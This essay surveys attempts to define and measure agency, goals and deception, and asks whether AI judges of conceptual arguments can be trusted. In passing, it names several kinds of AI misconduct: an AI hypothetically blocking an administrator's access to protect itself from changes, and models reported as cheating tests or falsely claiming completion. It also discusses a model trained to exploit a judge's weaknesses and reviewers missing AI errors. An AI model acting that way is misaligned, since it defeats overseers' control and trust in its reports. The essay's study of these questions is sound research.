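Researchers have tried to measure the third condition, having a goal, more often than the others. In 2024, Matt MacDermott and colleagues proposed scoring how well we can predict a system's decisions by assuming it is pursuing a given goal. If the goal is to reach some cheese, a mouse that wanders at random gets the lowest score, and one that always takes the single best route gets the highest.

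Rajcic and Søgaard argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) that no such score can be objective. If the maze contains no cheese, every route is equally good, and a mouse looking for cheese can't be told apart from one wandering at random. This shows little, because the mouse can be tested in a maze that does contain cheese. They also admit that the 2024 measure already gives a score of zero when a system can't affect the outcome.

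The argument about how finely to describe goals is better. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just food, and may want it now or later. Offering it bread would test whether it wants cheese or just food, but no finite set of tests could separate all the possibilities. An AI system that blocks an administrator's access to its server might be protecting the server from intruders or protecting itself from changes, and the difference could matter a great deal.

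Another difficulty is that goals interact. Suppose two mice compete for the cheese and one moves away from it. The other has to work out whether the first mouse is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Exact calculations for such cases grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This is a serious practical problem, but a quantity can have a definite value even if it is hard to calculate.

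Rajcic and Søgaard also tested whether goals are visible inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained other programs to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. These programs did no better than chance, and Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks don't encode goals directly. The experiment is weak evidence for that, because sorting data points is hardly a goal and very different weights can produce the same behaviour. The programs might have done much better if they had been trained on the networks' activity instead of their weights. Vennemeyer and colleagues found separate directions for two kinds of sycophancy in network activity.

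They conclude that a score describes how well a model fits a system, not a property the system has by itself. They accept that such scores can be useful if researchers state their assumptions. Two laboratories that used the same goal, maze and formula should get the same score, so the score is objective enough for many purposes. But the question "How goal-directed is this chatbot?" has no single answer until someone names the goal.

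### A hierarchy of information processing

Two newer proposals try to make agency measurable. Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that frame-dependence would make agency a property of a perspective instead of a system. They look for a condition in how a system turns its input I into its response R, apart from random noise:

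- **Class I:** R = αI. The system scales its input and has no memory.
- **Class II:** R = T[I]. The system transforms its input by a fixed rule T and may have a memory.
- **Class III:** Rₜ = Tₜ[Iₜ], where Tₜ₊₁ = G(Tₜ, Rₜ). The rule itself changes, depending on the system's past responses.

They predict that only Class III systems can be agents, though not all of them are. They tested the classification on simulations of a thermostat, a memristor (an electrical component whose resistance depends on the voltages it has received before), and an adaptive memristor, which also adjusted its own sensitivity. In plots of output against input, the thermostat showed two fixed levels of response, the memristor retraced the same loop, and the adaptive memristor's loop drifted over time.

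The simulation shows that the three devices behave differently, but it doesn't test the claim about agency, because nobody thinks any of them is an agent. The simulated thermostat followed a fixed timer regardless of its input. A real thermostat applies a threshold to the temperature, which would put it in Class II. Kagan and colleagues list simple thermostats under both classes, neither of which would make them agents.

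A deeper problem is that Kagan and colleagues' condition seems to need a frame too, because the line between Class II and Class III depends on how someone describes the system. The adaptive memristor adjusts its sensitivity according to fixed equations, so if we treat its sensitivity as part of its memory, the whole device follows one fixed rule and belongs to Class II. Likewise, if we treat the notes of a coding agent with fixed weights as memory, it is in Class II and can't be an agent. If we treat them as part of the rule that turns requests into code, it is in Class III and might be one. Kagan and colleagues could reply that only slow changes count as changes to the rule, but they would then have to say how slow a change must be.

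### Counting what a system can bring about

Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, build on a theory from neuroscience in which a system chooses actions by combining beliefs about the world with preferences about what it will observe. They require an agent's actions to be intentional, rational and explainable, and use a quantity called empowerment to measure degrees of agency. Empowerment is the most information, in bits, that a system's choice of action A can carry about its next observation O:

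empowerment = max I(A; O),

where the maximum is over all the ways of choosing between actions. In simple cases, it is the base-2 logarithm of the number of actions with distinguishable results.

Their example is a simulated maze with three actions. Going left or right is equally likely to lead to cheese or an electric shock, and the simulated animal can't then change the result. The third action reveals where the cheese is.

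| Situation | Actions with distinguishable results | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2, because left and right look equally risky | 1 bit |
| Stuck on the left or right | 1 | 0 bits |
| After looking at the clue | 3 | 1.585 bits |

Wilson and colleagues treat these as intermediate, zero and high agency. But the animal's beliefs about how the maze works and its love of cheese stay the same throughout, and only its situation and information change. A person locked in a bare cell would also score close to zero, and most of us would say they had lost their freedom, not that they had stopped being an agent.

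The score also depends on which observations count. In a standard software version of the maze, the animal also observes its own position, so every action has a distinguishable result and empowerment is at its maximum from the start. Wilson and colleagues suggest counting only the observations that the system has preferences about. That would restore the original scores in the maze, where researchers set the preferences. For a chatbot, they would first have to settle what it prefers, a question that Rajcic and Søgaard think has no objective answer.

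Wilson and colleagues use the scores to predict which kinds of control will work. Systems with zero empowerment respond only to physical constraints, those in the middle also respond to direct controls and changes to their preferences, and those at the top need social rules or other influences on their preferences. Wilson and colleagues derive these predictions from the maze and don't test them by trying any controls.

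Neither proposal includes a test on a real AI system, but engineers could test the prediction about control fairly easily. They could give copies of a coding agent different sets of tools, estimate how many distinguishable results each copy can produce, and compare how well blocking a command works with how well a written rule against using it works. If written rules worked no better, relative to blocked commands, for copies with more tools than for copies with fewer, that would be evidence against the prediction.

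## Is judging a definition easier than writing one?

An engineer who needs a definition of "agent" can ask an AI system for twenty and pick one. This works only if the engineer can recognise a good definition without being able to write one. For some problems, a right answer is easier to recognise than to find. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,633 takes a while, but anyone can check 89 and 97 by multiplying them, whoever suggested them.

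### Rejecting and accepting

Rejecting a definition can be easy because one counterexample can be enough. For example, a rock maximizes some utility function but isn't an agent, so maximizing some utility function doesn't make something an agent. Accepting a definition is harder, because a conceptual engineer would need to know that no serious counterexample remains, that the definition has the right purpose, and that nobody has overlooked a much better one.

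One counterexample is enough to show that a definition is flawed, but a judge can't rule out counterexamples, however many cases the definition gets right. A failed search is stronger evidence for a definition when the judge is good at finding counterexamples. Suppose 50 of 100 definitions have a serious counterexample, and a judge finds it 80% of the time and never raises a false alarm. The judge rejects 40 definitions and passes 60, of which 10 are flawed, or about 17%. A judge who finds only 20% of the counterexamples passes 90 definitions, of which 40 are flawed, or 44%. Both judges are always right when they reject a definition, but the second judge's approval only raises the chance that a definition is sound from 50% to about 56%.

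Real judges raise false alarms too. In Drucker and Mahowald's study, the judge model accepted about twice as many counterexamples as people did. Even a valid counterexample to an explication is only a drawback, so someone still has to decide whether it matters enough to reject the explication.

Looking for a better definition is harder still, because the judge has to think of other definitions, which was the writer's job. Choosing between two existing definitions is much easier, because the judge doesn't need to know whether a third would beat both. The engineer can therefore hope to find the best of the twenty definitions, though it may still be bad.

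### Work that people can check only by thinking

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) asks whether AI systems could do the research needed to make more powerful AI safe. He thinks this depends heavily on how well people can evaluate the work. Some research can be judged by a number, such as a model's error in predicting text. Physicists and biologists can run experiments, and mathematicians can check proofs. But in philosophy, and in forecasts about the distant future, people often have to judge the work by thinking and arguing, without ever seeing the answer.

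Carlsmith calls this last sort of work conceptual research. The label depends on how people can check the work, not on how original it is. Einstein's theory of relativity was a huge conceptual advance, but it doesn't count, because physicists could test its predictions and check its mathematics. Attempts to formalize agency, such as the one by Kenton and colleagues, do count, because a proof can't show that a formalization captures the intended idea.

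Carlsmith thinks people have a fairly poor record of evaluating conceptual research, since their disagreements about it are common and hard to resolve. He accepts that philosophers often agree on which work is good and which objections are forceful, even when they disagree about the answers, but he still finds the remaining disagreement worrying.

Definitions are a mixed case. Researchers can test empirically whether a definition of deception helps predict which answers will cost users money. But Carlsmith's category depends on what people can test before they need a verdict, and a definition's fruitfulness often becomes clear only later.

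In the online discussion of the essay, one critic replied that the three kinds of research are a distraction and that only the difficulty of verifying a piece of work matters. Another commenter described a problem with using AI systems as reviewers. If a model names an important idea that a theory is missing, a researcher can usually check. But if the model reports that nothing is missing, the researcher can't tell whether that is true, or whether the model overlooked something or was just being agreeable.

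A third participant suggested a lower standard, that a model shouldn't be much worse than human researchers at raising important considerations. That seems reasonable for definitions, since the International Astronomical Union adopted its definition of "planet" without proving that no better one existed.

In a later essay, *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith raises a difficulty that more careful checking might not remove. Philosophers often extend a concept to unfamiliar cases, and there may be no objectively correct way to do this, though people may still care a great deal about how it's done. His main example is manipulation. Suppose a very capable AI system needs to work out whether some way of talking to a person would be manipulative, and it can predict which descriptions of the situation would lead the person to say yes and which would lead them to say no. It can't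 just ask, because choosing how to ask may itself be manipulative. An AI system that explains its own definition of manipulation to the people judging it could have the same problem.

### Errors that reviewers miss

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) distinguish two reasons why a task can be hard to evaluate. The task can be fuzzy, meaning that it has no clear criteria for success, or human judgement on it can be systematically flawed. Recognising a bus in a photograph is fuzzy, but people do it very well. The dangerous tasks are those with both problems.

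Judging definitions probably belongs in the second group, at least sometimes. Two people can disagree about a definition without either being mistaken if they want it for different purposes. But if both approve a definition of "agent" without noticing that it includes rocks, they have both made an error.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that training an AI system on human approval will leave mostly the errors that reviewers don't notice. Suppose a system writes 100 definitions. Forty have a flaw that reviewers always notice, and ten have a flaw they never notice. Training on the reviewers' verdicts removes every noticeable flaw and leaves the hidden ones as common as before. Only ten of the next 100 definitions are flawed, down from fifty, but reviewers approve all 100, so their approval no longer helps anyone find the bad ones.

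Training could also make some hidden flaws more common. For example, a vague phrase might win approval because each reviewer interprets it to fit their own view.

Reviewers could try to make the task easier by splitting it up. Deciding whether a definition covers the odometer seller, for example, is easier than deciding whether the definition is good. But reviewers would still have to judge how much each case matters, and Bowkis and colleagues point out that splitting a task helps only if people judge the parts more reliably than the whole. Someone also has to combine the answers, which may all depend on the same mistaken assumption.

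The paper makes an argument and doesn't report an experiment. It cites evidence that current models make many errors on difficult work. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete, for instance, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of samples. These figures don't show that reviewers miss such behaviour, and Bowkis and colleagues say that many errors of this kind are still fairly easy to catch. To count the errors that reviewers miss, researchers need tasks with known answers. One proposal is to use tasks that only experts can judge unaided, and to see how well other people judge them with help.

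A missed error matters more when people can't correct it later. Physicists believed for decades in an aether that carried light waves, but gave it up after experiments and a better theory. A company can likewise revise a bad definition of deception when customers complain. Bowkis and colleagues worry about decisions that people might not be able to reverse, such as releasing a dangerous system because they wrongly judged it safe.

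### Rating the criticism instead of the conclusion

In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) try to work around the lack of correct answers by asking people to rate arguments instead of conclusions. Two people who disagree about utilitarianism may still agree that a particular objection to it is good. The dataset contains 951 critiques of 442 short texts, called positions, on topics such as ethics, decision theory and AI safety. Language models wrote about half of the critiques.

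Raters give each critique seven scores from 0 to 1:

| Score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How badly the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false |
| Strength | How far the critique succeeds in refuting those claims |
| Correctness | How much of what the critique says is true |
| Clarity | How well a careful reader can work out what it means |
| Dead weight | How much of it contributes nothing |
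| Single issue | Whether it concentrates on one problem |
| Overall | How good the critique is, all things considered |

Centrality multiplied by strength estimates how much of the position the critique refutes. If the product is 0.25, a reader who was certain of the position should now be about 75% confident.

One position is that this argument derives a moral conclusion from purely factual premises: Aunt Dahlia thinks Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and everything she believes is true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the premise about what Aunt Dahlia thinks already contains an "ought". Three raters gave this critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, because reporting someone's moral belief isn't making a moral claim, but Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9. Another critique, that the "ought" is hidden in the premise that all her beliefs are true, received 0.95, 1 and 1 from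 raters.

This rubric could be used on critiques of definitions, but people would first have to decide how to treat repairs. Raters should lower a critique's strength somewhat if a small and obvious change to the position would answer it, unless the position proposes a method or an experiment. Suppose a definition of deception leaves out "on purpose", and a critic objects that it counts a clerk who misread the timetable as deceptive. If the definition is just a claim about deception, the missing words are easy to add, so the critique loses some strength. If engineers are going to run the definition on a million answers as written, it is more like a method, and the critique should keep its full strength.

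Emery Cooper supplied 946 of the dataset's 1,458 ratings, and five other people supplied the rest. To measure agreement, four to six people rated the same 52 critiques without seeing each other's scores. They then spent seven or eight hours in meetings discussing their disagreements, with instructions not to change a score just because others disagreed. A weighted measure of the differences, on which 0 is perfect agreement, gave these results:

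| Ratings compared with the final average | Average difference |
|---|---|
| Individual raters before discussion | 0.081 to 0.127 |
| Individual raters after discussion | 0.058 to 0.069 |
| GPT-5 | 0.169 |

The comparison favours the humans, because each person's final ratings are part of the average. A fairer comparison uses the 209 critiques that both Cooper and Caspar Oesterheld rated. Oesterheld's scores differed from Cooper's first scores by 0.139 on average, while GPT-5's differed from them by 0.208. So the two humans did agree more closely, but the raters shared many interests and some were close colleagues. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that other raters might have agreed less.

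They also report that raters who held opposite views of one critique's conclusion agreed strongly when rating the critique itself. This supports their idea that arguments are easier to rate than conclusions. But they measured agreement only on critiques, not on conclusions, so the result can't show how much easier arguments are to rate.

One of the three large disagreements that remained after the discussion concerned a critique of a position on what freedom is. The position is that only active interference by other people can make someone less free. The critique is that it would be odd to call a person born without legs free to walk, but a person whose government removed their legs at birth unfree. Four raters gave the critique overall scores of 0.35, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78, and they disagreed mainly about how convincing the comparison was. This is only one example, but the critique closely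 resembles a counterexample to a definition.

### A larger dataset and an index

By August 2026, the dataset had grown to 1,461 arguments against 560 positions, with 2,140 ratings. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combines it with two other tests into a single score for language models. Judging arguments counts for 60% of the score, and the other two tests count for 20% each.

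One of these is a consistency test, in which separate copies of a model answer related questions and their answers are checked against each other. For example, the probability that a seller deceived a buyer can't be lower than the probability that the seller deceived the buyer and made a profit. The index uses 567 human-approved checks of this kind. People who disagree about deception can agree that a model has failed such a check. But a model could pass them all and still be wrong about every case, like the car dealer whose prejudices were coherent. The remaining test has 407 multiple-choice questions in decision theory, many about situations in which someone can predict the model's behaviour.

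The highest score as of 10 August 2026 was 73.6 out of 100, by Claude Opus 5. Because human ratings are noisy, Cooper and colleagues estimate that even an ideal judge would score only about 85 on the arguments. With full marks on the other tests, the highest realistic score is

0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91.

Scores had risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024, so newer models may well have come closer to 91.

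A high score on the arguments mostly means agreeing with one person. Cooper rated all but 16 of the 1,461 arguments, and many have no other rating. One careful rater will probably apply a rubric more consistently than a changing group, but if Cooper has an unusual view of what makes a comparison convincing, models earn points for sharing it.

A high score also doesn't show that a model is strict enough. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, the score for judging arguments is the correlation between the model's overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. A model that rated every argument too high by the same amount could still get a perfect score. It could rank critiques correctly, but it couldn't be trusted to decide which ones justify changing a definition.

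### Training a better judge

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* (2026) describes an attempt to improve a judge by training it on these expert ratings. The model, Qwen 3.6-27B, reads a position and a critique and gives a rating from 0 to 9 without writing out any reasoning. The main measure penalizes the model for ranking critiques of the same position in the wrong order. If an expert gave two critiques 0.9 and 0.2 and the model rates the second one higher, the penalty is the difference, 0.7, so misordering two nearly equal critiques adds very little.

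Training reduced this error in all five splits of the data into training and test sets. It closed about half of the gap to Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model that was allowed to reason before answering.

Much of the improvement came from bad critiques. One of the test sets contained 100 critiques that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower:

| Author of the worthless critique | Number | Scored 0.9 or above before training | After training |
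|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 58 | 29% | 0% |
| Human | 42 | 10% | 0% |

The fluent, confident style of the model-written critiques may have impressed the untrained judge. But many of these critiques were chosen for the dataset partly because judge models disagreed about them or rated them highly, so they were already more likely to fool a judge. The table therefore can't show how much of the difference is due to style.

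Training changed the order of the judge's scores, so it didn't just lower them all equally. The trained judge also kept its advantage on reworded text, so it hadn't merely memorised phrases. In Mandarin translation, it did worse than the untrained model on two of the five test sets. The researchers tried training for twelve rounds instead of three on one split of the data, and this reduced the errors further in both languages. The judge could still be relying on superficial features that survive rewording, such as how many separate points a critique makes.

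### Using the judge as a target

The results so far don't show that the obvious next step, training another model to write critiques or definitions that the judge rates highly, would work. A judge that accepted 3% of worthless critiques would still have about a 5% chance of rejecting every one in a sample of 100. If a model in training wrote 1,000 worthless critiques, that judge would accept about 30, and training would reward whatever those 30 had in common.

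The people and models that produced the test's critiques also weren't optimizing for this judge's scores. A writer trained against the judge would be, so by Goodhart's law the scores may become a worse measure of quality. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* predicts that exploiting the judge's weaknesses will be a major problem. Researchers could check for this by having experts rate samples of the writer's work during training, without seeing the judge's scores. If the judge's scores keep rising while the experts' scores level off or fall, the writer is probably learning to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Paying experts would be expensive, but they would need to rate only a small sample.

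Some people doubt that such training is desirable even if it works. In *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning*, williawa (2026) argues that current AI systems are safe largely because they are relatively weak at this kind of reasoning.

### Rating the definitions themselves

The experts in these studies rated criticism of positions and weren't asked to rate how well a definition served a stated purpose. Ratings of criticism can only partly replace ratings of definitions. If the best critique anyone has found refutes 70% of the case for a definition, at most 30% is left, but when it refutes only 10%, the definition may be excellent or the critics may not have looked very hard.

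Planting mistakes would help distinguish these possibilities. Carlsmith suggests adding subtle errors to philosophical arguments and seeing whether people can find them with AI help. Someone could do the same with definitions, for example by deleting a necessary condition from half of them, and measure what share of the flaws the critics find. That share would be a rough estimate of the figure given as 80% or 20% in the earlier example, though planted flaws may be easier to find than those an author overlooked.

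A different experiment could test whether judging is easier than writing. Fifty people would each write a definition of deception meant to help predict which chatbot answers will cost users money. Each person would then choose the best of ten definitions written by others. The experimenters would measure how well all the definitions predict losses in a new set of conversations. If people chose at random, the chosen definitions would do about as well on average as the full set. If the chosen definitions do clearly better, people can recognise better definitions than they usually write, and it makes sense for the engineer to ask for twenty.

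## Do the criteria settle disagreement or move it?

An engineer and a colleague may choose different definitions as the best of twenty that an AI system has written. Carnap's four criteria ought to help them settle the disagreement, but two researchers who applied the criteria to definitions of intelligence also chose different ones. Their disagreement is close to a test of whether the criteria help.

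### Two researchers, two winners

Wang (2019), in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". He means that the system has limited capacity, that new tasks can arrive at any moment and need an answer in time, and that the tasks can be about anything. Chen defines intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately and benefit from the prediction. Wang and Chen each chose their own definition as the winner, so neither was a neutral judge.

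Wang and Chen considered different candidate definitions of intelligence. Wang compared five broad approaches, which define intelligence by the structure of the brain, human behaviour, the ability to solve hard problems, functions such as learning and planning, or general principles of rational behaviour. He placed his own definition in the last group. Chen compared definitions based on IQ scores, complex problem solving, reward maximization, adaptation to an environment, efficient learning, and prediction, then extended the one based on prediction.

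They also interpreted the criteria differently:

| Criterion | Wang | Chen |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity | Covers normal humans, leaves room for animals and aliens, excludes ordinary programs | Fits what people mean when they call someone intelligent |
| Exactness | Draws a sharp line, or shows how to determine degrees of intelligence | Uses unambiguous words that mean the same for people and AI systems |
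| Fruitfulness | Gives researchers a clear goal and guides the design of an AI system | Can be tested at a reasonable cost, with results that carry over to the real world |
| Simplicity | Is easy to think with | Has a short statement and few assumptions |

Carnap asked only for exactly stated rules. The concept of temperature has them, even though it draws no line between warm and cold. For Chen, "memory" would be a bad word in a definition of intelligence, because we can add memory to a computer but not to a person. Neither of them judges fruitfulness as Carnap suggested, by counting universal statements.

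Despite these differences, both reject IQ scores as a definition of machine intelligence, for much the same reason. Developers can build a system that does well on an IQ test and little else.

Chen rejects Wang's definition as too broad, although Chen cites a survey in which it was the most popular of nine definitions, with 56% of respondents agreeing. Chen's counterexamples include viruses that infect several species, tardigrades that survive freezing, and birds whose migration is partly instinctive. Most of these fail because Wang counts as adaptation only changes that happen within a system's lifetime and depend on its experience, and he explicitly contrasts intelligence with instinct. A tardigrade that survives freezing because its ancestors evolved that ability isn't adapting in his sense.

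Chen also objects that adaptation is a reaction to the present and leaves out planning. But Wang describes adaptation as using past experience to predict future situations, so the two definitions are closer than the verdict suggests. They differ mainly on whether success is required. Wang counts a system as adapting if it adjusts sensibly to its experience, even if the world then changes and the adjustment makes things worse, while Chen requires that the predictions be accurate and that the system benefit.

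Chen judges the winning definition more leniently than its rivals. Chen faults "reward" and "prediction" for meaning different things in people and AI systems, but the winning definition relies on "predict" and "benefit", which have the same problem. Chen defends the definition's exactness by saying that it is closer to how humans predict, but this is an argument about similarity. Chen also accepts that whether an animal licking a wound is behaving intelligently depends on whether the observer thinks licking helps. Two observers could therefore apply the definition correctly and reach opposite verdicts.

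A careful third person could correct the misreading and the uneven marking. Those corrections might not produce a single winner, though, because Wang wants a definition that guides people who build AI systems, while Chen wants one that allows fair comparisons between AI systems and humans.

### What the commentators disputed

In 2020, the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* published several commentaries on Wang's article. Crosby and Shevlin (2020), in *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, accept most of his definition but want success at tasks to count slightly more. They think this would bring the definition closer to how people talk about intelligent animals and human experts. Thórisson (2020), in *Discretionarily Constrained Adaptation Under Insufficient Knowledge & Resources*, also builds on Wang's definition. These disputes are much narrower than "What is intelligence?", and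 the one about success is the same one Wang and Chen have.

In *A Broader, More Inclusive Definition of AI*, the computer scientist Peter Stone (2020) disagrees with Wang about more than the wording. He is happy with Wang's definition as one among many, but doesn't think the field needs to agree on one. He also says Wang's definition isn't exact enough, because readers can understand "adapt to its environment" only by studying two and a half pages of explanation. This isn't obviously a fault by Carnap's standard, since exact rules can take up several pages, but Stone seems to want the one-sentence definition to be exact by itself.

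Rapaport (2020), in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, objects that Wang set out to define artificial intelligence but defined only intelligence. Rapaport defines AI as the branch of computer science that tries to understand cognition computationally, where cognition includes belief, emotion, language, learning and much else. Wang had warned against defining intelligence with vague words like these. Rapaport replies that making them precise is part of the field's work. That is reasonable for a definition of a research field, which has to cover unfinished work, but it would be a poor answer to someone asking whether a particular program is intelligent.

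People who accepted Wang's aim mostly argued about details. The larger disagreements were about whether to have a single definition at all and which concept to define.

### Where the disagreement goes

A critic could conclude that Carnap's criteria never settle anything. According to this relocation thesis, people who accept the criteria will still disagree about the explicandum, the cases, the purpose, how to measure each criterion, and how to weight them. Each of these caused problems for definitions of intelligence. Rapaport and Wang had different explicanda, Chen raised cases that Wang thought he had excluded, and Wang and Chen had different purposes and measured fruitfulness differently.

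Two people could agree on every score and still choose different definitions, because they could combine the scores differently. Wang says that the final choice is a compromise or "weighted sum", and that researchers choose the weights subjectively. Chen instead rejects any definition that does very badly on even one criterion. Suppose one definition scores 2 out of 10 for similarity, 9 for exactness, 9 for fruitfulness and 6 for simplicity, while another scores 6 for everything. With equal weights, the first wins by 26 to 24. But if a score of 2 counts as very bad, Chen's rule excludes the first and the second wins.

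The same thing happened with the formal model of reflective equilibrium, where the choice between theories of deception depended on the weights. It also happened with agency, where the frame determined whether a thermostat counted as an agent.

Sometimes people hide a disagreement in a vague phrase. *What is Meant by AGI?* (Xu, 2024) aims for a consensus definition of artificial general intelligence, which requires adaptation to open environments with limited resources "according to certain principles". Xu acknowledges that the principles are the controversial part and that people can describe them in different ways. Wang and his critics could probably all accept this definition, but only because they could each fill in their own principles.

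The historian and philosopher Thomas Kuhn noticed something similar in the 1970s about how scientists choose between theories. He listed five values that scientists share: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. *Theory Choice with Ordinal Grading* (Boyer Kassem, 2026) summarises his argument that scientists can disagree about what an imprecise value means and how to weigh conflicting values. Kuhn concluded that scientists have no single algorithm for choosing a theory.

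One of Kuhn's examples was the choice between Ptolemy's astronomy, which put the Earth at the centre, and Copernicus's, which put the Sun there. An astronomer who judged simplicity by the work needed to calculate a planet's position would have found the two systems about equally simple. But Copernicus needed only one circle per planet to explain why planets sometimes seem to move backwards, while Ptolemy needed two. An astronomer who judged simplicity by the number of circles had a reason to prefer Copernicus. Both astronomers valued simplicity, and neither was making a mistake.

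The philosophers David Plunkett and Tim Sundell argue that a dispute about how to use a word need not be empty. They describe many such disputes as metalinguistic negotiations, in which each side uses a word in its own way to argue that people should use it that way. One example is an argument about whether the racehorse Secretariat was an athlete. Both sides may know exactly how fast he ran and still disagree, because whether he counts as an athlete affects whether he deserves a certain kind of admiration.

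Stone's dispute with Wang fits this description well. Stone worries that a narrow definition could exclude people by dictating what counts as AI. If journals and funders adopted Wang's definition, much useful research would no longer count as AI, and the people doing it would have good reason to object. People in such a negotiation may sincerely believe they are arguing about intelligence rather than a word, so it helps to ask them what would change if the other side won.

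The relocation thesis is not true of every explication, though. *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis* (2026) treats Turing's definition of computability, which logicians already accept, as a model explication, and contrasts it with the concept of a feasible procedure, one that people could carry out in practice. The usual proposal counts a procedure as feasible if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. But a procedure that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps on an input of size n meets this condition, and nobody could carry out the 10¹⁰⁰ steps it needs for an input of size 10. How many steps are too many depends on the size of the inputs and how long people can wait. Logicians could ignore such limits when they defined computability, because they were asking what is possible in principle.

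### A cycle among three definitions

Kuhn thought scientists could reasonably combine shared values in different ways. Okasha (2011), in *Theory choice and social choice*, considers the more worrying possibility that there is no acceptable way to combine them. He treats the criteria as voters and the theories as candidates.

Suppose three definitions of deception, A, B and C, have these rankings:

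| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | A | B | C |
| Exactness | B | C | A |
| Fruitfulness | C | A | B |

A is better than B on similarity and fruitfulness, so it wins that comparison by two criteria to one. B beats C by the same margin, on similarity and exactness, and C beats A on exactness and fruitfulness. Each definition loses to one of the others, so majority voting across the criteria produces no best definition.

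If people compare two definitions first and then compare the winner with the remaining one, the choice of first pair decides the result. Starting with A and B makes C the winner, starting with B and C makes A the winner, and starting with A and C makes B the winner. Awarding two points for first place and one for second leaves all three definitions tied at three points.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the problem isn't limited to majority voting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* sets out his conditions, which Okasha applies to theories. Applied to definitions, they are:

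- **Ordering:** the result ranks the definitions without cycles.
- **Unrestricted domain:** the procedure works for any rankings the criteria might produce.
- **Unanimity:** if one definition is better than another on every criterion, it comes out ahead.
- **No dictator:** no single criterion always determines the result.
- **Independence:** the result for two definitions depends only on how each criterion ranks those two.

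With three or more definitions and at least two criteria, no procedure satisfies all five conditions. Kuhn held that shared virtues don't fully determine which theory to choose. As Marcoci and Nguyen (2017) explain in *Objectivity, Ambiguity, and Theory Choice*, Okasha's argument goes further, suggesting that these virtues can't determine the choice at all.

The condition against dictators is less compelling for criteria than for voters. A dictator in an election is unfair to the other voters because their interests are neglected, but a criterion such as exactness has no interests. Philosophers who think fruitfulness is the whole aim of explication could rank definitions by fruitfulness and use the other criteria only to break ties. This rule satisfies the other four conditions, though people who care about similarity for its own sake wouldn't accept it.

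### Ways out

Even without a complete ranking, people can reject a dominated definition, meaning one that is worse than some rival on at least one criterion and better on none. The philosopher Seamus Bradley argues that Okasha's conclusion depends on expecting too much of rationality. On a modest view, people could be rational if they rejected dominated candidates, even with no rule for choosing among the rest.

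How much it helps to rule out dominated definitions depends on the number of criteria. If the rankings are unrelated and contain no ties, on average about 4 of 20 definitions are undominated on two criteria, 7 on three and 11 on four. Real rankings may be related. Fewer definitions will survive if some are bad on every criterion, and more will survive if the more exact definitions tend to rank lower on similarity. Adding a criterion can make the choice harder, because a definition that would otherwise be dominated may do well on it.

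The ratings of the four published definitions of deception show that this method is useful but risky. The standard definition was at least as good as the pattern definition on all four criteria, and better on similarity and exactness. It also dominated the signalling definition. But the pattern definition was the better choice for a company that reports how often its chatbot misleads customers. Rejecting it there would have been a mistake, because the ratings weren't made for that purpose. People should rate the definitions for a particular purpose before they reject any.

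Another way out is to use more information than rankings provide. *Theory choice and social choice* explains that Okasha borrows this idea from the economist Amartya Sen and uses it to explain Bayesian reasoning and statistical model selection. A Bayesian can express a preference for simple theories as a higher prior probability and fit with the data as another probability, then multiply the two. The description lengths used earlier to compare definitions work similarly, because they measure both a definition and its exceptions in bits.

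Here is how scores could break the cycle. The numbers are invented, but they agree with the rankings above:

| Definition | Similarity | Exactness | Fruitfulness | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 4 | 6 | 19 |
| B | 8 | 9 | 1 | 18 |
| C | 2 | 5 | 7 | 14 |

A wins with equal weights, and B wins if exactness counts double. The disagreement has moved to the weights, but it is also smaller. C can win only if similarity gets less than an eighth of the total weight, so people who think similarity deserves more can drop C without agreeing on exact weights. Of the remaining two, A wins whenever exactness has no more weight than fruitfulness. Someone who wants B therefore has to explain why exactness should matter more than fruitfulness, which is much easier to discuss than "What is deception?"

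This assumes that the scores are meaningful. The philosopher Jacob Stegenga has criticised Okasha's use of Sen's idea, and the assumption is open to doubt for definitions. An agreement score can measure similarity, but nobody has a comparable scale for fruitfulness.

Boyer Kassem considers grades such as "good", "fair" and "poor" as an alternative to rankings. Grades require less than numerical scores, and one simple way to combine them is to take the middle one. If we leave out simplicity, the least important criterion, the causal-game definition of deception has a middle grade of "good" in small games, the standard and pattern definitions have "fair", and the signalling definition has "poor". Middle grades can't form a cycle, because grades have a fixed order. But people still have to agree that "good" exactness is worth about as much as "good" similarity.

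In *Mr. Fit, Mr. Simplicity and Mr. Scope* (2013), the philosopher Michael Morreau challenges the assumption that each criterion could rank the options in any order. Voters can change their minds about candidates, but a one-line definition is always shorter than a page-long one, so a procedure for choosing definitions doesn't need to handle the reverse case. Morreau makes this point with Toy Science, a simplified model of theories and criteria. However, he concedes that Toy Science has a "rich" range of possible rankings, which is all that related theorems require, so those theorems still limit theory choice to some extent. Okasha later replied to both Morreau and Stegenga.

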